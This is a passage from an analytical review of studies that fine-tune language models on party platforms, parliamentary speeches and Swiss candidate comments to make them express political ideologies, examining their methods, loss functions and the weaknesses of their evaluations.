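Here c is the probability, according to a separate language model, that two statements contradict each other. The weight w is -1 for neighbouring positions, and otherwise it equals the number of steps between them. In one pair, with a contradiction probability of 0.74, one speaker calls gay marriage offensive and another mentions attending a gay wedding. This pair would add 4 × 0.74 = 2.96 to the score if the statements represented opposite ends of the spectrum, but would subtract 0.74 if they represented neighbouring positions. The program kept swapping statements in and out as long as the score improved.

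This selection makes American politics look more orderly than it is, because the search discards sets in which politically close groups disagree or opposing groups agree. Paschalides and colleagues kept a fifth of the ranked sets for testing, and the rankings became more distinct in several cases. But the test uses the same task and selection as the training, so it can't show whether the models' political views changed more broadly.

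The last exercise has no political slant, so the correct answers are the same for a progressive and a conservative. The model reads a bill and lists its subjects. The correct answers come from the Congressional Research Service, which indexes legislation for Congress. For the Unborn Child Pain Awareness Act, they include abortion, anaesthetics and women.

### Two stages of training

The base models were Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all released in 2023 or 2024 and since superseded. The team trained them with LoRA at rank 16 on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

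The first stage used the platform clozes, the bills and question-and-answer data to train left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist versions of each base model. The second stage used the rewritten statements and the rankings to train the left-leaning model further into progressive-left and left-wing versions, and the right-leaning model into right-wing and conservative-right versions.

The paper and the poster describe the question-and-answer data of the first stage differently. The paper's list of training data includes IdeoINST, a set of slanted answers from Chen and colleagues' earlier study, and the poster mentions "existing datasets" at this stage. If IdeoINST was the material in question, three of the final models learned from roughly these numbers of examples:

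| Training material | Progressive-left | Centre | Conservative-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clozes | 819 | 800 | 718 |
| Bills | 3,264 | 3,264 | 3,264 |
| IdeoINST answers | 6,601 | none | 4,442 |
| Rewritten statements | 6,843 | 2,093 | 4,411 |
| Ranked sets, including those kept for testing | 1,275 | 1,300 | 1,275 |

Platform sentences make up about 4 per cent of the progressive-left model's examples and 5 per cent of the conservative-right model's. Paschalides and colleagues report no ablation, in which training is repeated with one component left out, so we can't tell from their results what the platforms contributed. The simplest ablation would be to retrain the models without the clozes and compare the scores. Other researchers could try this, because the team published its models and data on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in a 20-item collection called *LLM Nuanced Ideological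 Manipulation*.

Every training example also opened with the same instruction, describing the model as "an entity with a strong and unwavering political ideology". The instruction doesn't specify the ideology, so the model has to learn it from the examples. The sample test answer in the appendix also comes after this instruction. The scores may therefore describe how the models behave when told to be ideological, rather than how they answer ordinary users, whose questions would not include the instruction.

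### Wider gaps on political questionnaires

The team tested each model in three conditions: untrained with the ideology's name in the prompt, trained without the name, and trained with it. It did not report how the untrained models scored without an ideology in the prompt, so the results show differences between models but not how far training shifted each model's opinions.

On the Political Compass Test's economic axis, training widened the gap between the progressive-left and centre models considerably.

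| Models compared | Gap when prompted | Gap when trained | Trained gap statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-left and centre | 2.44 | 7.38 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Progressive-left and left-wing | 0.74 | 1.03 | No (p = 0.52) |
| Right-wing and conservative-right | 0.44 | 1.88 | No (p = 0.17) |

A gap of 7.38 points is more than a third of the scale. It could have grown because the progressive-left models moved left, the centrist models moved right, or both.

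The trained centre models also differed significantly from the left-wing and right-wing ones, so the five positions form distinguishable left, centre and right groups on this axis. These groups correspond to the three models from the first stage. The second stage, which used rewritten statements and rankings, had no statistically detectable effect on the distance between neighbouring positions. Some of the similarity between neighbours comes from the design, since each pair started from the same first-stage model.

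The other questionnaires gave similar results. On the Political Coordinates test, which runs from -100 to 100, the gap between the progressive-left and conservative-right models grew from 4.2 points to 28.5. Two ten-question quizzes separated some of the trained models but none of the prompted ones. Adding the ideology's name to the trained models' prompts changed little. It reversed the order of the two right-wing models on Political Coordinates, but the difference between them was not significant with or without the name.

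The p-values look too small. Some are 10⁻²⁷ or less, which fifteen trained models could hardly produce with one score each. The team mentions multiple runs and probably counted each as a separate observation. It also set the models to give nearly the same answer every time, so repeated runs would make the p-values much smaller while adding little new evidence.

In one example from the appendix, the conservative-right Phi-2 was asked about greater social acceptance of transgender people and chose "somewhat bad for society", the fourth of five options. In the same answer, it affirmed everyone's right to self-identify and called for treating everyone with respect, but the questionnaire score reflects only the chosen option.

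### Does training beat prompting?

Paschalides and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning aligns models with an ideology much better than naming the ideology in a prompt. Their bill-voting test supports this less strongly than the questionnaires do.

In this test, each model decided whether it would co-sponsor 1,000 real bills. The team then added the model to the co-sponsorship table as if it were another member of Congress and calculated its ideology score. Each pair of figures in the table below shows the prompted model's score, then the trained model's. The paper gives no average for conservative-right legislators, but its other statistics imply about 0.82.

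| Position | Real legislators | Phi-2 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-left | 0.114 | 0.148 / 0.238 | 0.121 / 0.227 | 0.111 / 0.263 |
| Left-wing | 0.246 | 0.249 / 0.361 | 0.201 / 0.337 | 0.222 / 0.277 |
| Centre | 0.452 | 0.461 / 0.465 | 0.426 / 0.504 | 0.376 / 0.461 |
| Right-wing | 0.691 | 0.739 / 0.781 | 0.754 / 0.720 | 0.785 / 0.625 |
| Conservative-right | about 0.82 | 0.868 / 0.883 | 0.882 / 0.789 | 0.870 / 0.793 |

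The prompted model is closer to the real average in 10 of the 15 comparisons, including all six on the left. All three models trained to be progressive-left score above 0.22, the team's boundary between progressive-left and left-wing politicians, so by that standard they are left-wing.

Training looks better under other ways of scoring the test. The paper also reports z-scores, which express each model's distance from the real average in standard deviations, and treats a value between -1 and 1 as good alignment. Seven of the 15 prompted models and seven of the 15 trained ones meet that standard. Thirteen trained models and eight prompted ones meet a looser criterion, which seems to require only that a score fall within the middle 95 per cent of real legislators. The z-scores imply averages for real legislators of about 0.16 for the progressive-left and 0.31 for the left-wing, which differ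 from those in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The prompted progressive-left models are closer to the average than the trained ones on either set of figures.

The paper's discussion describes at least one of these numbers incorrectly. It presents a change in the centrist Phi-2's z-score from 0.275 to 0.375 as an improvement, but a z-score further from zero means a worse match.

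Training had opposite effects on the two kinds of test. It tripled the gap between progressive-left and centre on the Political Compass, but narrowed it on the bills for all three models, for instance from 0.31 to 0.23 for Phi-2. This is probably because the bill prompts named the sponsor's party. A model with "progressive-left" in its prompt can simply support Democrats' bills and reject Republicans', whereas a trained model without the label has to connect the party to an ideology that the prompt doesn't name. When the team restored the label, the trained Phi-2 and Mistral moved back towards real progressive-left legislators, to 0.206 and 0.155, but Llama 3 did not.

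The comparison may also have disadvantaged prompting on the questionnaires. The paper defines its base models as models that were not fine-tuned for specific tasks. If that means they had no instruction tuning, they would have been poor at following any prompt. The much newer models that Bućan and colleagues tested responded strongly to longer instructions. The Cyprus results are evidence about small models from 2023 and 2024 that were given little more than the name of an ideology.

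### Flemish platforms without other political text

Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) at Ghent University later ran an experiment with party platforms as the only political source. In *Digital Pantheon*, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, on the main Flemish parties' platforms for the 2019 election, training a separate set of LoRA matrices for each party.

The training examples are made from whole platforms rather than selected sentences. A program first splits each platform into passages at its headings. Where there is no heading, Gemma classifies whether the next block of text continues the same topic. Gemma then generates at least one training example in Dutch for nearly every passage. Each example has a question a citizen might ask, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The preferred answer restates the party's commitment in the first person, with "we will"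 in place of "the party proposes". The rejected answer either argues from an opposing ideology or avoids taking a side.

The training has a supervised stage on the preferred answers, then a preference stage on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Van Mulders and colleagues argue, but did not test, that supervised training alone adds a partisan style on top of the model's neutral habits, and that the model returns to those habits when someone challenges it. Some of their rejected answers take the opposing side, so the model has to learn the party's position to prefer the other answer. Others are merely evasive, and the model can learn to prefer the alternative by becoming more assertive on any subject.

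Platforms differ in length, and the team dealt with this by setting the number of training steps in proportion to the number of examples:

steps = (examples / examples per step) × passes through the data

A party with 1,000 examples gets 1,000 / 2 × 5 = 2,500 supervised steps and 1,000 / 1 × 3 = 3,000 preference steps. A party with 2,000 examples gets twice as many of each, so a longer platform means more training in total, even though each example gets the same number of passes.

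The team then had three of the models negotiate a coalition agreement on 22 policy topics. The models represented the parties that formed the real government in 2019: the Flemish nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. Another language model checked each provision of the simulated agreements against the platforms. Over three simulations, 57 per cent of provisions came from a platform, intact or weakened, and 14 per cent combined several parties' commitments. The remaining 29 per cent had no basis in any platform, including an invented target of spending 1.15 per cent of gross national product on education. The checking model also compared the provisions with the real 2019 agreement and found full counterparts for 10 per cent and partial ones for 36 per cent. No human experts have checked its judgments.

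These figures are little help in judging what the training did, because each model also received up to five relevant passages from its party's platform before it responded. An untrained model with the same passages might have done as well. In preliminary tests, an untrained model favoured moderate parties when it acted as the formateur, the negotiator who drafts the agreement, while a party-trained model did not. This is the only hint that the training made a difference. Van Mulders and colleagues leave a comparison with untrained models to future work and report no score on a left-right axis, so their experiment isolates platforms as a training source but does not measure how large a shift they produce.

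Other recent projects use parties' positions without training on platform text. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trains on German parties' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire, with 646 training questions for the Christian democrats and another 30 for testing. These answers give an explicit position on every question. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives GPT-4.1 Mini the most relevant paragraphs of 15 British parties' 2024 platforms and uses it to infer each party's stance on a list of policy questions. For a researcher who only needs to know what a party has declared, this second method is simpler than fine-tuning and easier to check against the source. But it can't show whether training on a platform would change a model's answers on subjects the platform doesn't mention.

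## Training on speeches from the European Parliament

A party adopts one platform per election, but its members make speeches all year. In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) trained copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on speeches from the European Parliament, then compared the copies' answers to an election questionnaire with those of real parties. Meta released the model in July 2023, and newer models have long surpassed it, so the results are dated, but no later study seems to have repeated the experiment.

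The Parliament has more than 700 members, who sit in cross-border groups of national parties. Germany's CDU, France's Republicans and Greece's New Democracy, for example, belong to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The experiment used the EPP and four other groups, which were the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, the Greens, the radical-left European United Left, and the far-right Identity and Democracy.

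### Turning speeches into answers

Chalkidis and Brandl downloaded 87,221 speeches from 2009 to 2023 from the Parliament's website, along with each speaker's name and group, the date and the title of the debate. About 47 per cent of the texts were in English. Where no official English translation existed, they used M2M-100, a small translation model, to produce one.

Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) made each training example by putting the debate's title in place of T in the question "What is your opinion on T?" and using the speech as the answer. A sample record in *EU Debates*, the published collection of speeches, is a speech that Michèle Striffler of the EPP gave in French on 15 September 2011 in "Famine in East Africa (debate)". If the title was left unedited, the question was "What is your opinion on Famine in East Africa (debate)?" The answer starts "Mr. President, Mr. Commissioner, dear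 colleagues" and moves on to the humanitarian situation in the Horn of Africa.

This conversion takes little work because nobody has to write a question for each speech. However, a title names a subject rather than a proposal, so the question gives the speaker nothing to agree or disagree with. Members of every group probably deplored the famine, so a copy trained on speeches like these learns more about how politicians address a chamber than about what distinguishes one group from another. Chalkidis and Brandl also used only supervised fine-tuning, so training never included an opposing group's speech as an answer to avoid.

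A separate copy of the model was trained on each group's speeches with LoRA, for ten passes. The EPP had 25,455 speeches and the Greens 6,398, so the EPP copy was trained on about four times as many examples.

### The questionnaire

The test was EU and I, a voting advice application for the 2019 European election. It has 22 statements, such as "Euthanasia should be legalised", each with five possible answers from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The statements fall under seven themes: liberal society, environmental protection, European integration, economic liberalisation, financial restrictions, immigration restrictions, and law and order. One answer can count towards several themes. For example, agreeing that immigration should be more restrictive raises the scores for immigration restrictions and for law and order, and lowers the score for liberal society.

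Only two statements concern the environment and only two count towards immigration restrictions. If a theme's score is the average of its answers, changing one of those answers from one end of the scale to the other moves the score by half the scale.

The questionnaire's creators recorded the official answers of national parties, each with a supporting passage from the party's programme or public statements. Chalkidis and Brandl combined these answers into a position for each European group.

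Before training, Llama 2 Chat refused to take a position on any of the statements. When asked about immigration, it chose the neutral option and explained that it was "just an AI". Chalkidis and Brandl therefore replaced its standard system prompt with three alternatives and pooled the results. The shortest instructed the model to always answer, and the longest also allowed it to be biased and take a stance. The starting position in this experiment was therefore measured with prompts that pushed the model to give an opinion.

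### Which copies matched their party

The paper charts its results without printing scores, so readers can see the direction of each shift but not its exact size. The copies trained on speeches from the Greens and from Identity and Democracy came close to their parties, both in the options they chose and in the reasons they gave. The United Left copy matched its party only when Chalkidis and Brandl judged it by its reasons, and even then it was slightly more favourable to the EU than the party. They describe a similar result for the Socialists and Democrats copy, which was slightly less favourable to the EU. The EPP copy clearly differed from its party on both measures.

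The paper's conclusion groups the Socialists with the EPP as broad parties for which the method works less well. This does not fit well with the description of the Socialists' results, which resemble the United Left's. The method clearly failed only for the EPP.

Identity and Democracy's match is more informative than the Greens'. Chat models of that period tended to lean left and libertarian, so the Greens copy probably started near its target, while the far-right copy started far from it. The experiment had no copy trained on control text or on a mixture of all groups' speeches. But parliamentary language alone can't explain why the five copies ended up with different political positions, because they shared the same starting model, question format and parliamentary style.

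### When the option and the reason disagree

After choosing an option, the copies gave justifications that often contradicted it. A copy might pick "completely agree" and then argue against the statement. Terry's sports-trained model showed a similar contradiction on gay marriage.

The mismatches probably arose because the copies learned from thousands of long speeches and no multiple-choice questions, so the training had a strong effect on the prose that a copy writes and a much weaker one on the letter that comes first. A misprint in the paper's question template is another possible cause. The template lists "I completely disagree" as both the first and the last option, although the sample conversations with the untrained model have the correct wording. If the prompts for the trained copies had the same error, it would have caused some mismatches by itself.

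Scoring only the answer letters would have marked the United Left copy as a failure, although anyone reading its full answers would have thought it a fairly good imitation of the party. Letter-based scoring can also make the opposite error and assign a copy a position that its explanation contradicts.

Reading the reasons was feasible here because 22 statements, five copies and three system prompts gave at most 330 answers, but a study with many parties would produce too many to read. Chalkidis and Brandl also acknowledge that their own view of politics affected their annotations. The paper doesn't mention hiding from the annotators which copy had written each answer, and annotators who know that an answer comes from the far-right copy may find far-right views in it more easily.

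They suggest having the model reason before it chooses. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tested this on newer models, without fine-tuning, in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*. The models played individual members voting on 47 real proposals. Reasoning first raised Llama 3.1 70B's weighted F1 score from 0.772 to 0.793, where always voting in favour scores 0.666. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved more, from 0.687 to 0.728. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse overall, but with one version of the prompt its share of votes in favour fell from 95 to 84 per cent, closer to the real 77. These figures measure accuracy, not whether the option a model chose matched the reason it gave, so they support the suggestion only indirectly.

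### Why the EPP copy missed

Chalkidis and Brandl rule out a shortage of data as the explanation for the EPP copy's result, because the EPP had more speeches than any other group. The training loss fell in much the same way for all five copies, so the EPP copy had not simply failed to learn its text. They suggest that the EPP is a "big tent" whose members disagree, which would make the group's name an unreliable label for the views in any one speech.

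The training loss shows how this could happen. Suppose 60 per cent of a group's speeches on a measure support it and 40 per cent oppose it. If p is the probability that the copy speaks in favour, its average loss on that choice is

L = −[0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)]

This is lowest when p = 0.6. A copy that has learned the speeches perfectly would argue for the measure six times in ten and against it four times in ten, but the questionnaire compares its answers with a single official position.

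The explanation is plausible, but Chalkidis and Brandl offer it as an untested hypothesis. Some of their own results count against it, because disagreement between the EPP's national parties can't explain why one of those parties, the CDU, is hard to predict. Before the fine-tuning, they asked the original model to predict how national parties would answer the questionnaire, counting only agreement or disagreement. The model did worst on the EPP's members, and it was right only 50 per cent of the time for the CDU. When Chalkidis and Brandl judged the German parties' positions themselves, they matched 90 per cent of the Greens' official answers but only 75 per cent of the CDU's.

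The model still did poorly on some centre-right parties when it was given supporting passages. Given the passages without the party's name, it was right about the CDU 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the German Greens. It got every scored environmental answer wrong for the CDU, the French Republicans and New Democracy, with or without the passages. Perhaps centre-right parties qualify their statements more on these subjects, or combine positions that a model is unlikely to predict together.

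*Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (Chalkidis, 2024) tested Mixtral, a later and larger model with no extra training on speeches, on the 2024 edition of the questionnaire and found similar difficulties. Mixtral predicted 82 per cent of parties' answers correctly, against 64 per cent for Llama 2, but its accuracy ranged from 50 to 95 per cent depending on the group. It did well on the Greens and Identity and Democracy and less well on the EPP, the liberals and the Eurosceptic conservatives. The EPP's answers are therefore hard to predict without training on its speeches.

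The dates of the speeches provide another explanation. The table shows these dates for each group, along with the group's voting record and how well the original model predicted the answers of the group's members from their names. The voting records come from *Review of the 9th Legislature of the European Parliament* (Bernard and Corlin, 2024).

| Group | Speeches | Share from 2010–2012 | Agreement in votes, 2019–2024 | Answers predicted before training |
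|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 6,398 | 20% | 91% | 81% |
| Identity and Democracy | 6,970 | 24% | 60% | 68% |
| United Left | 6,780 | 27% | 81% | 79% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 20,042 | 30% | 87% | 73% |
| EPP | 25,455 | 43% | 83% | 48% |

The two copies that matched best had the smallest shares of speeches from 2010 to 2012 in their training data, and the EPP copy had by far the largest. The questionnaire records positions from 2019, so the EPP copy may have learned positions the party had changed by then. With only five groups, the pattern could be a coincidence, but the age of the speeches fits the results at least as well as internal disagreement does. Identity and Democracy had the least united voting record of the five, yet its copy was one of the two that matched best.

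Two further experiments would help distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could first train a copy of the model on only the EPP's speeches from 2014 to 2019. There are 4,974 of these, almost as many as in the Greens' whole set. If that copy still matched the EPP poorly, the researcher could train separate copies on the speeches of individual national parties. Better matches would then suggest disagreement within the group.

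### How well speeches show a group's position

The voting figures may understate how much a group's members disagree, because party leaders can persuade members to vote for things they dislike. Speeches may reveal more. *Look who's talking* (Slapin and Proksch, 2010) found that members often speak when their national party and their European group are in conflict. They speak to explain the national party's position to the group, and to build a good record with the national party, whose support they need for re-election. A speech by an EPP member may therefore explain why the speaker rejects the EPP's line. This supports the big-tent explanation, since a group could vote together and still supply contradictory training text.

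Even so, McElroy and Benoit surveyed experts and found that the groups held distinct positions on two separate dimensions, left-right politics and the powers of the EU. Speeches may show the second more clearly. *Position Taking in European Parliament Speeches* (2009) used word counts to find the main line of conflict in the debates, and reports that it reflected partisan divisions over European integration. A copy trained on a group's speeches could therefore learn the group's position on integration better than its position on left-right issues such as tax.

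Time limits also affect what members say. Under its rules of procedure, the European Parliament (2019) sets aside up to 30 minutes at the start of each session for speeches of up to a minute on any matter of political importance. Members can state a grievance in that time but can't explain a policy. If the collection files these speeches under a general heading, the question made from that heading doesn't name their subject.

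Chalkidis and Brandl used Llama 2 Chat to sort the speeches by theme. European integration, economics, and law and order came up much more often than the environment, immigration or individual rights. The copies trained on speeches by the Greens and by Identity and Democracy still did well, perhaps because those groups bring up the environment and immigration whatever the debate is about.

Machine translation adds errors. In the sample record, Striffler addressed "Madame le Commissaire", and the translation model turned this into "Mr. Commissioner". That mistake is harmless, but a lost negation would reverse a speaker's position. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) tested how well Gemma, Qwen and Llama models translate European Parliament speeches between 21 languages. The models translated speeches from the main parties of left and right better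 than those from outsider parties, and Lerner and Yvon note in their later study that the Greens' speeches were also translated poorly. If M2M-100 has the same weakness, its errors most affected the speeches of the groups whose copies matched best, so translation errors are unlikely to explain the EPP's result.

The groups themselves also changed over the fourteen years of speeches. Identity and Democracy was founded in 2019, but 3,441 of the 6,970 speeches under its name (49 per cent) date from before that year, so they must come from earlier groups or from members who joined later. According to Bernard and Corlin, the 12 members of Hungary's Fidesz left the EPP during the 2019–2024 term, so the EPP's training text probably includes years of speeches by a party that no longer belongs to it. Chalkidis and Brandl acknowledge that the time gap between the speeches and the 2019 answers may have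 caused errors, and they planned to study how the groups' positions changed over time.

### Newer models and parliamentary speech

The largest later project, *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025), fine-tuned five newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on speeches from both houses of the UK Parliament. The 447,778 speeches date from 2015 to 2022, and 59 per cent are by Conservatives and 24 per cent by Labour members. The researchers trained each model on all parties and named the party in the prompt, instead of making a copy for each party. They didn't ask the models for their opinions.

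They judged the models by the speeches they wrote. One of their measures converts each speech into a list of numbers that represents its content, then finds which political orientation's average speech it most resembles. The orientations run from -6 (far left) to +6 (far right), and the score is

score = similarity × (1 − distance / 12)

Here the distance is the gap between the orientation the prompt asked for and the one the speech most resembles. If the prompt asks for a far-left speech and the generated speech most resembles centrist speeches, with a similarity of 0.6, the score is 0.6 × (1 − 6/12) = 0.3.

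Fine-tuning raised this similarity score for all five models. Llama's average went from 0.397 to 0.488 and Mistral's from 0.417 to 0.437. But a model can raise its score by sounding more parliamentary in general, without sounding more like the party it is meant to imitate. Koniaris and colleagues found that their measures distinguish between parties and orientations, but they used no human judges. A model could also sound like a Labour member because it has learned the opposition's habits of speech, and still answer a questionnaire as it did before.

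For each vote, Kreutner and colleagues put anonymised speeches by the groups' representatives in the prompt instead of the training data. When they replaced these with generated speeches arguing the opposite case, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell only to 0.753, from 0.772 without reasoning. The description of the politician evidently had more influence than the debate, and the national party was the strongest predictor in that description. This is another reason to label training speeches by national party instead of European group.

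Their models were least accurate on Identity and Democracy, the United Left and the Eurosceptic conservatives. The models that Chalkidis and Brandl trained for the first two had given answers close to those parties' own on the questionnaire, which records declared positions rather than votes.

Researchers have also used politicians' records without fine-tuning. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) uses data from the US Congress to find a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity that corresponds to partisan identity. Strengthening or removing this pattern while the model wrote could reverse its stance, but also changed its tone and led it to invent authorities. Style and position are evidently hard to separate inside the model as well as in the training text. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* links language models to the legislative records of individual Swiss lawmakers from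 2003 to 2023, then combines the lawmakers of each party. Because the individual records stay separate, a user can trace disagreements within a party that training on its pooled speeches would blur.

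## Training on statements by Swiss parliamentary candidates

Before an election, most candidates for the Swiss parliament fill in the questionnaire of smartvote, a voting advice application that Politools has run since 2003, and they can add a short comment to explain each answer. These comments respond to set questions, unlike speeches in the European Parliament, for which Chalkidis and Brandl had to make a question out of each debate's title. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) used the comments to train Llama 3 8B to speak for whichever Swiss party a prompt names. Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT 3.5, their main point of comparison, are now long out of date.

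### Comments written in reply to a question

Candidates answer either 30 or 75 questions on the smartvote website, choosing between yes, rather yes, rather no and no. About 85 per cent of candidates have a profile, and one voter in five consults the site before an election. Stammbach and colleagues obtained about 100,000 candidate comments on about 200 questions from the 2015, 2019 and 2023 elections. They trained on 92,986 of these comments, three quarters of which were in German and nearly all the rest in French.

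Candidates were asked whether the state should spend more on reducing health insurance premiums. One replied, "Yes, the state must invest massively more in combating rising poverty." To make a training example, the team only had to put the question in the prompt and use the comment as the answer. To make one from a political platform, someone has to invent a question or blank out words, and the platform may not mention the subject at all. The questions also clarify some comments, such as "Long-term abuse of solidarity is counterproductive," which is hard to interpret without knowing that the candidate was asked whether rich cantons should pay less to poor ones.

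Smartvote answers are fairly good evidence of what a politician will do. In *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour in Parliament*, Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2010) compared members' answers with their later conduct in the Swiss parliament between 2003 and 2009 and found that the two matched about 85 per cent of the time. An earlier version, *The Strength of Promissory Representation* (2009), used 34 smartvote questions that later came up in parliament. These figures cover only candidates who won seats, and only their answers, not their comments. Stammbach and colleagues also used individual candidates' comments as examples of their whole party's views.

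### Pairs of comments and the ORPO loss

The prompt is an instruction to answer as a Swiss policy adviser who belongs to party P and to give an opinion on question Q in language L. The preferred and rejected answers are both real comments on Q, in L, by candidates. The preferred one is by a candidate of party P, and the rejected one is by a candidate of another party. Some other projects use pairs written by a model instead.

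Candidates from different parties often agree. If a Social Democrat and a Green both support a measure, the training still treats the Green's comment as the wrong answer for the Social Democrats. The model may learn to exaggerate small differences between allied parties.

The training method is odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed to fix a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a small model only on preferred answers, the probability of the rejected answers rose as well, because the loss contains no penalty for them. Two Swiss comments on the same question share much of their vocabulary and style, so supervised fine-tuning on the preferred comment could easily make the rejected one more likely too.

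ORPO starts from the model's average probability per token. For an answer y of m tokens to a prompt x, this is

P(y | x) = exp{(1/m) × [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]}

The averaging keeps long answers from looking unlikely merely because they are long. The odds of an answer are then

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

and the loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

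L = −log P(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ(log[odds(y⁺ | x) / odds(y⁻ | x)])

The first term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. The second term shrinks as the preferred answer's odds grow relative to the rejected one's. The function σ is the same as in direct preference optimisation. Unlike that method, ORPO needs no frozen copy of the model. The constant λ weights the second term, and Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

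Suppose two candidates were asked "Should the state do more to promote equal educational opportunities?" One, from the centre-left Social Democrats (SP), wrote "Equal opportunities are the foundation of our state". The other, from the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), wrote "Promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution". (The trained model gave these answers for the two parties.) When the prompt names the SP, the first answer is preferred. The table uses invented probabilities and λ = 0.1.

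| | P(SP comment) | P(SVP comment) | Supervised term | Odds term before weighting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Both comments become likelier | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Only the SP comment becomes likelier | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.96 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone would not distinguish between the last two rows. ORPO favours the last one, but only by 0.03, so most of the training still teaches the model to write like a candidate. When the prompt names the SVP, the preferred comment can become the rejected one, and vice versa.

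Stammbach and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but dropped both after informally checking the output. Their results therefore compare ORPO only with supervised fine-tuning and prompting, and don't show that ORPO is better than other kinds of preference training.

### Word overlap, style and human preference

The team tested the model on 14 questions from the 2023 election that were not in the training data. One measure was word overlap, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. In the paper's English version of the education example, ChatGPT 3.5 gave the SP and the SVP identical answers in favour of more state action, an overlap of 1. The trained model's two sentences above share only "the" out of 14 distinct words, an overlap of 0.07. Averaged over questions and parties,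 the ORPO model's overlap was 0.24, about half that of ChatGPT 3.5.

Low overlap shows that the answers differ, but not that any of them is right. Two random sentences would score well, and so would a model that swapped the SVP's and SP's views. The ORPO model also had an advantage on this measure because its training rewarded it for separating the parties' comments.

The team also used MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones. A separate language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the score approaches 1 as the two collections become harder to distinguish.

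| Model | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, untrained | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, supervised fine-tuning | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 with example comments in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.64 |

GPT-4o scored lower than ChatGPT 3.5, although it was a newer and stronger model. It is unlikely to have known less about Swiss parties, so the score probably reflects style and length more than political accuracy. Candidates write more briefly and bluntly than chat models do by default. Adding a few examples to ChatGPT's prompt doubled its score, which then exceeded that of supervised fine-tuning on all the comments. This also suggests that much of the gain comes from learning a writing style.

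The human evaluation comes closest to testing whether the positions were correct. A Swiss political science graduate compared pairs of answers from four models, with real comments for reference, and preferred the ORPO model's answer in around 60 per cent of cases. The team checked the graduate's choices against 40 comparisons that it had discussed at length with a Swiss mayor's help. Agreement was moderate (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.84 without ties.

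The result looks weaker when the preferences are broken down by reason. In 68 comparisons that involved the ORPO model and had a clear winner, the losing answer was inaccurate 35 times, less nuanced 27 times and otherwise worse 6 times. The ORPO model won 60, 44 and 50 per cent of the comparisons in these groups respectively, or about 36 of the 68 (53 per cent). The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the overall figure of 60 per cent, though a different treatment of ties might account for it. The model's lead on accuracy, about 21 wins in 35 comparisons, could easily be chance.

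Smartvote records each candidate's yes or no, so the team could have tested the model more directly by asking it for a yes or no in each party's name and counting how often its answer matched that of most of the party's candidates.

### Voicing a party on request

Stammbach and colleagues named a party in every prompt, in both training and testing. They measured how well the model expresses a party's view when told to, not whether its default answers had moved. Suppose a model initially supports more state action on education 90 per cent of the time, whichever party, if any, the prompt names. After training, it might support it 95 per cent of the time for the SP, 20 per cent for the SVP, and still 90 per cent when the prompt names no party. The model would have become much better at representing the SVP, but its shift, as the other experiments define it, would be zero.

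Training on comments from all parties could still have moved Llama 3's default position towards the average candidate, or towards the parties whose candidates comment most. To find out, the team would have had to give Llama 3 the smartvote questionnaire without a party's name, before and after training. They gave it only to ChatGPT, and 7 of the 12 candidates who agreed with ChatGPT most were Green Liberals or members of that party's youth wing.

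In the European Parliament experiment, by contrast, the questions named no political group, so each copy could resemble its group only if its default answers changed. A researcher who wants one model to speak for many parties doesn't need to change those defaults, but a test that names the party in the prompt reveals little about whether political text changes a model's opinions.

Prompting alone can also make a model answer like a particular party. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) prompted ChatGPT 3.5 with "You are" or "I am" followed by the name of a German party leader, then measured how its agreement with each party differed from its unprompted answers. This design measures the model's default and requested positions on the same questionnaire, which the Swiss study did not do.

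### Retrieving passages from platforms

A model can also report a party's position from platform text added to its prompt, without any change to its weights. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program splits the platforms into passages and stores them. When a user asks a question, the program adds the passages most similar to the question to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

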